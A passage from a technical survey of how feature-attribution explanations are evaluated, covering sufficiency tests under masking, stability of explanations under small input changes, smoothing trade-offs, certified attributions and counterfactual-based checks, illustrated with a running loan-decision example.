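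To illustrate with the loan rule, suppose every past applicant had two nearly equal scores. A network trained on their records might learn to output the larger score or the average of the two, because these hardly differ in the data. For B, the first network would output 0.60 and the second 0.59. If we keep x1 and set x2 to 0, the first still outputs 0.60 but the second outputs 0.30. The sufficiency of x1 is 0 for the first network and 0.29 for the second. The data give no reason to prefer either network, so the random starting weights might determine which one training produces.

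People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" if they also depend on the random seed or the designer's settings. Their example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which the model never saw during that training, yet every attribution compares the model's output for the real word with its output for this token.

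One study compared five ways of removing words from inputs to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models often adapted to classify text. For each method, the researchers removed the same random words and measured the loss of accuracy, on the assumption that a larger loss means a more unusual input. Substituting the mask token and blocking the model's attention to the removed words caused the smallest losses. Replacing each removed word's internal representation with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token. Averaging over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This result is hard to interpret because plausible substitutes can change a sentence's meaning, and a model that responds correctly to the new meaning will also lose accuracy.

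Their main remedy is to train the model on masked inputs too, by adding a copy of each training example with 50 to 95 per cent of its words removed and the label unchanged. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on normal ones by an average of 0.7 points. It also changed the sufficiency scores considerably. The table shows the results for SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another; lower scores are better.

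| Method | Ordinary BERT | BERT also trained on masked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 |

Anchors looks for a set of features that almost always preserves the prediction when the others vary. It beats LIME by 8 points on the ordinary model but loses by 4 on the model that has learned to handle masks, so the choice of training procedure could determine which method looks better. The two searches find sets of words that seem to preserve all of the ordinary model's confidence, but they lose about 15 points on the model that has learned to handle masks. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find some subset that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme. The effect on sufficiency was much smaller on their other datasets,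 while comprehensiveness under random search got worse on all of them, by up to 24 points.

Training on masked inputs produces a different model, so this remedy is available only to someone who can retrain the model and is willing to deploy the new version. Masked training reduces the influence of the random seed but, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, may not eliminate it.

### Correcting the output instead of the model

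Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose a correction that needs less computation. They study missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain classes when features are masked. One of their image models correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover other parts of the scan and leave the tumour visible. LIME and SHAP would treat the covered parts as evidence for the tumour.

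They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs, using a Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero when the frequencies match. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its raw class scores z to Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the decision on a masked input matches the model's original decision on the complete input. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is global, and each fit in their timing tests took at most five seconds. Because the bias grows with the share of features masked, they fit a separate correction for each share.

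The tests covered eight medical datasets of images, exam questions and tables. On one tabular dataset, MCal reduced the bias from 0.102 to about 0.00002, while retraining on masked inputs reduced it to about 0.006. On one image dataset, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009. MCal often beat retraining, but it usually did worse when it applied the same correction however much of the input was masked. Using the built-in handling of missing values in the tabular models' software increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets.

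On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP also got better sufficiency scores with the corrected model. MCal is trained to reproduce the original decision on masked inputs, even when the mask hides the evidence for that decision, so the improvement partly follows from the training goal and is weaker evidence than it seems. The bias measure counts only overall class frequencies, so a model could have no bias by this measure and still misclassify many individual masked inputs.

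### Stability under added features

Even with a well-chosen mask, the sufficiency metric tests only one masked input for each k. The label often changes when a few more patches of an image become visible, though a reader who accepts that the selected patches explain the label would expect it to stay the same. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the patches LIME selects from a photograph are enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more patches of the same photograph changes the model's answer to "coral reef".

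A selection is stable under added features, as Xue and colleagues define it, if revealing any further features leaves the decision unchanged. Every stable selection passes the fixed-baseline test, because revealing all the features restores the original input and therefore the original decision. However, a selection can pass the test without being stable. Take the fraud check that flags an application when exactly one of two addresses is foreign, and suppose masking replaces an address with "domestic". If both addresses are foreign, the application isn't flagged, and it still isn't with both masked, so the empty set passes the test. Revealing either address alone triggers the flag, so the empty set isn't stable.

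The property is weaker than worst-case sufficiency, because every other feature is either masked or keeps its actual value. It also differs from stability to input changes, because the input and its explanation stay fixed. For B, {x1} is stable under added features, even though the explanation may switch to {x2} for an almost identical applicant.

Checking every possible addition is usually impossible. If an image has 64 patches and the explanation selects 16, there are 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, combinations of the other 48 that could be added. Xue and colleagues therefore relax the requirement to cover only additions of at most r features, and call r the radius. They also define a version that starts from the complete input and removes up to r unselected features.

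Their guarantee relies on smoothing the model. The smoothed model averages the original model's outputs over many copies of the input, each of which keeps any given feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, so it changes the probability of any class by at most λ. After r additions, the leading class can have lost at most rλ and the runner-up can have gained at most rλ. The decision is therefore safe as long as

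r ≤ (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

where p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities. With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the bound is 2.4, which guarantees the decision against any two added features. Since the gap can't exceed 1, the largest possible radius is one feature at λ = 1/2, two at 1/4 and four at 1/8. Xue and colleagues choose the copies so that 64 runs of the model give the exact average.

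These guarantees are conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions that would change the decision on 250 images, the decision often stayed the same even with additions covering up to half the image. SHAP tended to need the fewest features to reach a radius of one and the plain gradient the most, but the researchers consider the differences too small to be decisive.

Larger radii also reduce accuracy, because a smaller λ hides more of each input. ResNet50, a convolutional image network, lost the most accuracy. Vision Transformer and the text model RoBERTa lost less, which Jin and colleagues think is likely because their training includes random masking. Xue and colleagues had also trained every model further on masked inputs, much as Hase and colleagues recommend. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so anyone who wants it has to use that model's less accurate decisions.

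### Estimating stability by sampling

Jin and colleagues avoid this cost by asking how often additions change the decision instead of whether any of them can. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that preserve it. To estimate the rate, they draw random additions, run the unsmoothed model on each, and count. By a standard inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples N satisfies

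N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

A sample size of N = 150 is enough for an error of 0.1 with 90 per cent confidence, regardless of the model, attribution method or number of features. Halving the error to 0.05 takes about 600 samples.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, but this certificate allows exceptions. If all 150 samples preserve the decision, we can be 90 per cent confident that at most about 1.5 per cent of additions change it. They note that statistical certificates may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

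A stability rate can also be high when a single added patch is enough to change the label. The images used by Jin and colleagues have 196 patches, of which the explanation selects 49 and leaves 147. Suppose that revealing one particular patch among the 147 always changes the label. Only about 7 per cent of the possible additions of up to ten patches include it, so the stability rate at that radius is about 93 per cent. Small additions hardly affect the rate, because there are far more ways to choose ten patches than one. Jin and colleagues mention a more conservative version, which computes a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest. In this example it would still be about 93 per cent, because each rate is an average over all additions of that size, most of which leave out the harmful patch.

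Stability rates were measured on 2,000 photographs and 10,653 short texts from Twitter, with the top quarter of features as the explanation. For the image models, LIME and SHAP had the highest rates, followed by two gradient-based methods, and random selections had the lowest. For RoBERTa, which was tested on the texts, all the methods had similar rates, so a good attribution method gave little advantage over random selection. Two explanations that look alike can also have quite different rates, so inspecting the highlighted patches cannot replace measuring the stability rate.

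Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, generally raised the stability rates and reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas the λ of 0.25 common in the earlier experiments reduced accuracy considerably more. Jin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the stability rate and prove that smoothing multiplies the bound's distance from 1 by λ. A bound of 0.8 would rise to 0.9 at λ = 0.5 if the distance to the decision boundary stayed the same. They tested mild smoothing on randomly selected features, so the improvement comes from making the model more stable rather than from choosing better features.

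### Networks trained to select sufficient subsets

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output a sufficient subset of features along with its prediction, rather than searching for one after training. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1 and selects those that score at least 0.5. It then makes a second pass with the selected features kept and the others changed. Training penalises wrong predictions, a different prediction on the second pass, and high total scores, which tend to make the subset larger.

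The second pass can use a fixed baseline, random values or an attack that searches for the most damaging values within a set distance, which approximates the worst-case test. The researchers trained image networks with such attacks, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.12. For comparison, they applied Anchors, SIS and a gradient-based search to ordinary networks. Each cell below gives the average share of the input in the subset, followed by the share of subsets that passed the test.

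| Method | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Large photographs (ImageNet) | Seconds per ImageNet explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 9.0% / 97.5% | 20.9% / 86.5% | 20.3% / 88.9% | 119 |
| SIS | 2.4% / 98.1% | 0.9% / 84.6% | 0.15% / 77.3% | 262 |
| Gradient search | 40.4% / 97.6% | 60.7% / 92.4% | 79.0% / 90.9% | 267 |
| Trained network | 1.4% / 99.3% | 13.0% / 90.4% | 0.5% / 80.9% | about 0.0001 |

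The trained network's clearest advantage is speed. It also produces small subsets, although about one in five fails the test on ImageNet. A subset that passes may still be insufficient, since a stronger attack might find a change that this one missed. Accuracy rose by 0.15 points on the digits and fell by 1.96 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 points on ImageNet.

The results on the digits are weaker evidence about the choice of pixels than they appear. The three methods for ordinary networks select between 2 and 40 per cent of the image, yet their subsets all pass about 98 per cent of the time. Most digits would probably keep their label under such small changes even with no pixels held fixed. A harder test, which sets all the other pixels to black, separates the methods much better. The pass rate is 16 per cent for subsets from Anchors, 17 per cent for gradient search and 46 per cent for SIS.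 A network trained for this test passes 96.5 per cent of the time, but it needs 24 per cent of the pixels and loses 1.26 points of accuracy.

When the other pixels are given random values, a trained network needs only 0.65 per cent of the image, about five pixels, and passes the sufficiency test 99 per cent of the time. Five pixels are too few for a person to recognise a digit, so a reader can learn very little from a subset that is sufficient for the network.

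On text, the trained networks selected more words than the other methods. For film reviews with the mask token as baseline, they kept 29 per cent of the words and passed 98.1 per cent of the time. SIS kept 23 per cent and passed 97.9 per cent of the time, but took 15 seconds per review, compared with about a thousandth of a second for the networks. Anchors exceeded a ten-minute limit on a fifth of the reviews. On SNLI, the trained network kept 39 per cent of the words and passed 96 per cent of the time, while SIS kept 13 per cent and passed only 49 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell by less than one point on both datasets.

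Bassan and colleagues ran the competing methods only on ordinary networks, trained without masked inputs, but trained their own networks on masked inputs throughout. Their higher pass rates may therefore reflect greater tolerance of masking as well as better feature selection. Running SIS or Anchors on a network trained with random masks would help separate these explanations. Training the networks their way also takes about twice as much computation as usual, or more when it involves attacks.

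### Token attributions in large language models

Large language models complicate the test because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each generated token has its own attribution. Deleting most of a prompt can also leave text that no longer reads as language. *Noiser* (2025) also objects that keeping or deleting whole tokens treats every selected token as equally important. It therefore uses a softer test, introduced by Zhao and Aletras in 2023, that randomly masks parts of each token's internal representation in proportion to its attribution score.

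Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this kind of test favours methods that give high scores to everything, simply because they keep more of the prompt. In their version, a token with a score of 0.8 is kept in 80 per cent of the masked copies. The result is 1 if the model's probabilities for the next token don't change, and 0 if they change as much as they would with the whole prompt blank, so higher is better. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and got 0.132, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 and got 0.089.

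Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the prompt. They repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and summarise the results as the area under the curve. They compared eight attribution methods with random scores on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using five datasets.

After the correction, random scores came last on average, but no attribution method clearly won. On one model, the eight methods averaged between 0.459 and 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. On the other, they averaged between 0.419 and 0.467, compared with 0.365. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the prompt, so a short list of their top-scoring tokens, which is what most users would look at, was no more sufficient than a random list. Huang and Chan can't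 tell whether the methods rank the most important tokens badly or the models need a lot of context to do the task.

The corresponding removal test ranked the methods differently. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on both models, though it did not stand out on sufficiency. Random scores beat at least two of the eight methods on each model. Both tests still blank out the model's internal representations of words, so controlling how much of the prompt is kept doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

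*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies the older sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics to six language models, but uses only seven prompts, too few to establish a general ranking of methods. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) selects whole sentences instead, which leaves a more natural prompt and requires no access to the model's internals. It prompts the model once with only the selected sentences and once with only the others, then measures how well each answer preserves the original output. Because a language model can express the same content in different words, one of the measures checks whether one text logically supports the other.

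The second score is then subtracted from the first to give a "faithfulness gap", and a large gap is supposed to indicate a good selection. *Noiser* similarly adds its sufficiency and removal scores. Combining scores in this way penalises redundant evidence. If a prompt states the decisive fact in two sentences, either sentence alone preserves the answer, but removing either one doesn't change it, so each has a gap near zero.

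## Experiments on the stability of attributions and what it costs

Stability tests make a small change to the input and compute the explanation again, whereas sufficiency tests keep the features in the explanation fixed and change the rest of the input. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used stability tests to show that LIME and SHAP could give noticeably different explanations for nearly identical inputs. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that someone could cause such changes deliberately. They altered images too slightly for a person to notice, which substantially changed the saliency map (a picture that marks the important pixels) but not the model's prediction.

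### Attacks on explanations

An attacker of this kind searches for the small change δ that does the most damage to the explanation:

max over δ of ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the same decision at x + δ

This is maximum sensitivity with the extra condition that the decision must not change. Applicant A, with scores of 0.40 and 0.39, is easy to attack. If an attacker lowers x1 by 0.006 and raises x2 by 0.006, the lender still denies the loan, but the gradient switches from x1 to x2. According to *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022), attackers can change a neural network's attributions more or less arbitrarily without hurting its accuracy. A plausible reason is that the network's decision boundaries are far from smooth.

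In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) describe a photograph that the model classifies as an abacus. After the attack, the prediction is the same, but the attribution map has nothing to do with the abacus. They also consider the reverse attack, which changes the prediction but preserves the explanation, so a stability test would not catch it.

LIME can give different attributions for the same input because it relies on random perturbations. Gan and colleagues ran it twice on the same image and got two different maps. Their remedy, MeTFA (Median Test for Feature Attribution), repeatedly adds noise to the input, computes an attribution for each noisy copy, and counts how often a feature's score exceeds a threshold. If the feature's median score were no higher than the threshold, the probability of exceeding it in at least 9 of 10 copies would be about 1 per cent. The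 test therefore works with few copies and without assumptions about how the scores are distributed.

For A, such a test would usually be inconclusive. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient favours x1 in only 53 per cent of copies, so a test at the 5 per cent level would need about 850 copies to detect this preference more often than not. More copies would make the median certain but not stable, because it would still be (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for A′, the applicant with A's scores reversed. On image models, MeTFA slightly affected faithfulness on the original input and considerably increased it on noisy copies.

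The measured instability also depends on the metric. Many researchers count how many of the top k pixels remain in the top k after the change. If a map highlights a vertical line one pixel wide and the line moves one pixel to the right, this overlap falls to zero, though a person would hardly notice. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* gives this as one reason even random noise can look like a strong attack, and proposes metrics that account for pixel location.

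Measured stability also depends on the kind of perturbation. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) argues that explanations get higher robustness scores when the perturbed inputs resemble real data. If A's two scores come from agencies that measure nearly the same thing, the scores tend to rise and fall together. Adding the same amount to both never changes which is larger, so the gradient stays the same. An attacker has no reason to keep the scores moving together, so a lender worried about manipulation needs the harsher test, which includes perturbations that don't resemble real data.

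### Moderate smoothing

Smoothing is the usual cure for instability, and the obvious worry is that it blurs the explanation until it no longer describes the model. Yeh and colleagues tested this with a measure they call infidelity. For a random change I, subtracted from the input, it compares the fall in output that the attribution predicts with the actual fall:

infidelity = average of (I · Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

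Suppose A's x1 falls by 0.10 and x2 stays the same. The gradient (1, 0) predicts that the output will fall by 0.10, but it falls only from 0.40 to 0.39, so the squared error is 0.0081. Infidelity is the average of such errors over a set of changes that the person running the test has to choose.

They prove that averaging an explanation over neighbouring inputs gives it a maximum sensitivity no higher than the neighbours' average. Its infidelity is at most C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) times their average infidelity. C₁ is small when the model's responses vary much less between neighbours than the explanation's predictions do. C₂ is small when the explanation's errors at different neighbours have opposite signs and so cancel. Smoothing therefore helps most when the explanation varies sharply between neighbours but the model does not. The bound is meaningful only if C₁ is below 1/4, a stricter condition than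 the paper states, and it guarantees an improvement only if C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) is below 1.

The experiments measured sensitivity as the largest change in the attribution across 50 random perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, and averaged the results over 50 images. Lower is better for both measures.

| Images and method | Sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
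|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

Smoothing never made infidelity or sensitivity worse in this experiment, so faithfulness and stability can improve together. The gain in faithfulness was large only on the digits, and on ImageNet it was about 4 per cent. The experiment also included an attribution designed to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from the image. On ImageNet, this attribution was the most faithful of all the methods, with by far the lowest infidelity (0.04), but also the least stable, with the highest sensitivity (1.33).

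When the researchers increased the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. They conclude that the right amount of smoothing improves both properties, and that the most stable explanations are not faithful.

### When stability costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines how robust its explanations are, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For other models, they combine the model with a kernel, a rule for weighting nearby points, and prove that explanations of the combined model are strictly more robust. But they argue that for any model this can make the explanation less faithful, and they prove it for SmoothGrad. Experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support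 the theory.

The drawback of smoothing is easiest to see with a kernel that averages the model's output over normally distributed noise. The gradient of that averaged model is the average of the original gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a slightly different model. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) makes the same criticism, that smoothing after training replaces the network with a surrogate that lacks the fine detail, even if the network relies on that detail.

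A lender could avoid the discrepancy by using the averaged model to make its decisions too, but then some decisions would change. With noise of 0.1, an applicant with 0.45 on both scores would get an output of 0.506 and be approved, although the original rule denies the loan.

Whether smoothing improves or harms faithfulness depends largely on how faithfulness is measured. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure can reduce to the distance between the explanation and the gradient. The plain gradient then scores perfectly, and any smoothing that changes it worsens the score. Infidelity instead evaluates the explanation over input changes of a definite size. The next table applies both measures to an applicant with scores of 0.40 and 0.30. For infidelity, the changes to each score are normally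 distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| SmoothGrad noise | Explanation | Steepest change anywhere | Infidelity | Squared distance from gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | Unlimited | 0.0028 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.76, 0.24) | 5.6 | 0.0016 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | (0.59, 0.41) | 1.9 | 0.0022 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | (0.53, 0.47) | 0.56 | 0.0027 | 0.45 |

The infidelity column falls and then rises, as Yeh and colleagues found on the digits, while the last column only rises. Infidelity is lowest when the smoothing noise is as wide as the input changes of interest. This holds for any reasonably well-behaved model if those changes are normally distributed. For changes of 0.1, smoothing with noise of the same width therefore doesn't make the attributions less faithful to those changes. Wider noise makes attributions more stable but less faithful on both measures.

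Smoothing can also make saliency maps more stable across retrained models. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studies how smoothing reduces a map's dependence on the training sample, and again finds a trade-off with fidelity.

### Optimising for several properties at once

Tadesse and colleagues argue that people should choose the balance openly instead of accepting whatever a method's settings happen to produce. Their method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), finds the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of losses:

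total loss = λ₁ · faithfulness loss + λ₂ · stability loss + λ₃ · smoothness loss + λ₄ · complexity loss

The user sets the weights λ. When all the inputs are known in advance, the main versions of the losses are:

- **Faithfulness:** the squared distance between each explanation and the model's gradient at that input, added up over all inputs.
- **Stability:** the squared distance between the explanations of each pair of inputs, weighted by how similar the inputs are.
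- **Smoothness:** the squared difference between the scores of each pair of features within an explanation, weighted by how similar the features are. Neighbouring pixels, for example, should get similar scores.
- **Complexity:** the sum of the absolute scores, which favours explanations with few non-zero entries.

If only faithfulness and stability count, with equal weights, the best explanations are (0.60, 0.40) for A and (0.40, 0.60) for A′. If faithfulness gets nine tenths of the weight, they are about (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). The weights matter to an applicant who treats the explanation as advice. A step of 0.12 in the direction (0.60, 0.40) takes A's x1 to 0.4998, just short of approval, while a step of the same length in the direction (0.85, 0.15) gets A the loan.

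The losses conflict for almost every model. The faithfulness loss is zero only if every explanation equals the gradient, and the stability loss only if all the explanations are the same. Both can be zero only if the gradient is the same everywhere, which makes the model linear. Tadesse and colleagues therefore state that no explanation can be best on all four properties unless the model is linear. Even a linear model may not bring all four losses to zero, because unequal weights on two similar features produce a nonzero smoothness loss, and the complexity loss is zero only if every score is zero.

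One experiment compared POE with SmoothGrad and LIME on simple formulas with three variables. Varying the noise in SmoothGrad and LIME often failed to trade faithfulness against stability, and calculus shows why for SmoothGrad. For a sum of cubes, the gradient in each variable is 3x², and averaging it over noise of standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². Every explanation shifts by the same amount, so the explanations become less faithful while the differences between them stay the same. For a sum of exponentials, smoothing multiplies the gradient by e^(σ²/2), or 1.65 when σ is 1, so the explanations become less faithful and also differ more from one another. Earlier guarantees for SmoothGrad depend on the model's steepest gradient, but the gradients of both formulas are unbounded.

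POE reached the best attainable trade-offs across the whole range, as expected, because the comparison used the same losses that POE minimises. The main experiments also gave every pair of inputs the same weight in the stability loss, however far apart they were. This requires consistency over the whole input space, which is stronger than requiring similar explanations for similar inputs, and SmoothGrad wasn't designed to provide it. But the failures on cubes and exponentials don't depend on this weighting, because smoothing doesn't reduce the local Lipschitz ratio there either.

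When inputs arrive one at a time, POE treats gradients at a set of reference inputs as noisy observations of an ideal explanation function. It estimates that function with Gaussian process regression, a standard way to fit a curve through scattered points. On an image network, with up to 1,000 reference photographs, the total loss quickly approached the loss POE could achieve with all the inputs known in advance. Some combinations of properties require slower optimisation, and Tadesse and colleagues list speed as a limitation.

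### Faulty explainer or unstable model

Instability can come from the explainer or from the model. The explainer may add variation that the model doesn't have, in which case a better explainer would remove it. Or the model may respond differently to similar inputs, in which case a stable explanation would hide the problem. Subhash and colleagues note that both occur, since explanations partly follow the model's curvature but some change faster than the model does.

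Running LIME twice on the same input isolates the explainer, because the model and the input are identical both times. For different inputs, one can compare how much the explanation changes with how much the output does. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the explanation changes much more than the model's outputs, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* splits the change in an explanation into two factors:

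change in explanation ≤ L_E · L · change in input

L limits how fast the output changes with the input, and L_E limits how fast the explanation changes with the output. The paper proves that no smaller constant works in general. Instability comes from the model if L is large and from the explainer if L_E is large.

By this accounting, the gradient at A looks like a faulty explainer even though it is correct, because a move of 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01 but can turn the gradient by 90 degrees. The gradient is also correct after the move. It describes how the model responds to changes in the input, and that response can differ between two inputs with almost the same output. Comparing outputs alone therefore can't settle whether the explainer or the model is responsible for the instability.

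*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) studies methods that remove features, assuming that the model's output changes by at most L times the distance between inputs. A Shapley value with a fixed baseline is an average of differences between two outputs, each of which changes by at most L times that distance, so the Shapley value changes by at most 2L times the distance. Exact Shapley values can therefore swing widely between similar inputs only if the model is steep. Estimated values may also swing because of sampling error, which repeating the calculation with more samples would show.

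Another approach is to keep the explainer and change the model. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained adversarially, on inputs altered to cause mistakes. With adversarial training, the gradient's maximum sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. The explainer was the same, so most of the instability came from the ordinary model. The fall in infidelity is harder to interpret, because even an explanation made of zeros has low infidelity if the model's output hardly changes. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a flatter model.

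This result fits Tan and Tian's claim that robust models automatically get robust explanations, provided that "robust" refers to how quickly the model's gradients change, which is what Fredrikson, Mardziel and Datta's (2020) condition for stable gradient attributions concerns. The attack on A's gradient showed that a stable decision isn't enough.

In an experiment described by Tiejin Chen, researchers trained many models with varying robustness to attacks on their predictions, then measured how robust the models' explanations were. Robust predictions came from a flat loss landscape, meaning that the model's error hardly changes as the input moves. Robust explanations came mainly from a high explanation loss at the start of the attack, so flattening the landscape was the wrong way to make explanations robust. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* found that adversarial training made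 attributions more robust on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

Sometimes both sources are real, and the right attribution depends on the size of the change. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two inputs that roughly follows their average but rises in small steps, alternately on one input and the other. The gradient assigns all the credit to the first input at (20, 11.9) and all of it to the second at (20, 12.1). Both attributions are correct for tiny changes, but raising the second input from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, which someone who trusted the gradient at (20, 11.9) would not expect. Smoothing over a wide enough area gives about (0.5, 0.5) everywhere, which is more useful to someone planning a change of that size.

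### Training for stable explanations

If the model causes the instability, its developer can train a different one. Yeh and colleagues show that limiting a model's curvature limits both the sensitivity and the infidelity of its gradient. They also derive an upper bound on the adversarial training loss that includes the size of the gradient and the curvature, and suggest that this is why adversarial training helps. But lowering the loss doesn't necessarily lower the terms in its upper bound, so the argument makes the benefit plausible without guaranteeing it.

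Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, aim for a stable list of top features instead. They object that the usual distances between explanations don't match what people perceive, and that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and may lead to an arms race with attackers. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), an earlier paper on their method, R2ET, reports the percentage of the top eight features that stayed in the top eight after an attack, on three public datasets covering income, bank marketing and criminal reoffending. Each cell gives the result for the gradient, then for Integrated Gradients.

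| Training | Adult (income) | Bank | COMPAS (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 / 71.8 | 83.0 / 88.1 | 84.2 / 94.7 |
| Adversarial | 68.4 / 60.0 | 80.0 / 82.6 | 84.2 / 82.4 |
| R2ET | 92.1 / 54.0 | 80.4 / 84.4 | 92.0 / 100.0 |
| R2ET without its curvature penalty | 97.5 / 57.3 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 91.0 / 93.6 |

Adversarial training never beat ordinary training here, unlike on digits. R2ET usually stabilised the gradient, but on the income data both versions made Integrated Gradients considerably less stable than ordinary training did. A developer who trains a model for stable explanations therefore has to test the explanation method that users will see. The extra stability doesn't seem to have made the explanations less faithful. In *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023), explanations of R2ET models did about as well as those of other models, or better, on three faithfulness metrics,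 including sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

### Certified attributions

Experiments can miss an attack that a better search would find, so some researchers want a proof that no small change can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a different method for each kind of model. For additive models and ensembles of trees, one can calculate stability exactly within each region of the input space. For small surrogate models, one can limit the steepness directly. For deep networks, exact limits are infeasible, so the paper relies on smoothing the explanation.

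If an attribution score always lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over normal noise of standard deviation σ limits its change to at most about 0.4/σ times the distance moved, whatever the network. With σ = 0.1, A's smoothed score for x1 is 0.528, and x1 stops being the top feature when the score falls to 0.5. The limit therefore guarantees that x1 stays the top feature within 0.007 of A. The nearest applicant with two equal scores is also 0.007 away, so no better guarantee is possible here. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed attribution, and this smoothing reduces faithfulness as much as any other.

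A prediction's certificate can hold when the explanation is no longer faithful, so the explanation needs its own certificate. The 2026 paper calls these cases "silent failures". For trees, it would certify faithfulness partly by using the fact that Shapley values add up exactly to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. As the rising and falling models showed, that is a weak guarantee for anyone who wants to know what a change would do.

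*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) combines robustness and fidelity into a single weighted "trust score". For some overfitted models, TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for trees, returns zero for every feature. The framework adds a tiny constant to each feature's score before rescaling the scores to sum to 1, so all features end up with equal scores. If the neighbouring inputs also get only zeros, the robustness score is the maximum of 1. With equal weights on robustness and fidelity, an explanation that contains no information then gets at least half of the maximum trust score.

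## Experiments on counterfactuals and their stability

A stable explanation can still highlight features that can be altered without changing the decision. Researchers test for this by having a search program alter only the highly scored features and counting how often the decision changes. The same kind of program generates the counterfactual explanations that people receive, so other experiments test whether it gives similar people similar advice.

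### Changing or freezing the top features

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, ask a generator for nCF counterfactuals for each of N inputs and count the valid, distinct ones it finds. They then give each feature j two scores:

necessity = (number found when only j may change) / (nCF · N)

sufficiency = (number found when all features may change − number found when all but j may change) / (nCF · N)

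Changing a feature with high necessity can usually reverse the decision on its own. Holding a feature with high sufficiency fixed usually prevents any reversal, which approximates the worst-case test. With one counterfactual requested, each of applicant A's scores has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0, because A can get the loan by raising either. Each of applicant B's scores has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1.

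Mothilal and colleagues argue that a good explanation needs both properties. This standard is hard for a single feature to meet, because changing that feature must be enough to reverse the decision, and changing only other features must never be enough.

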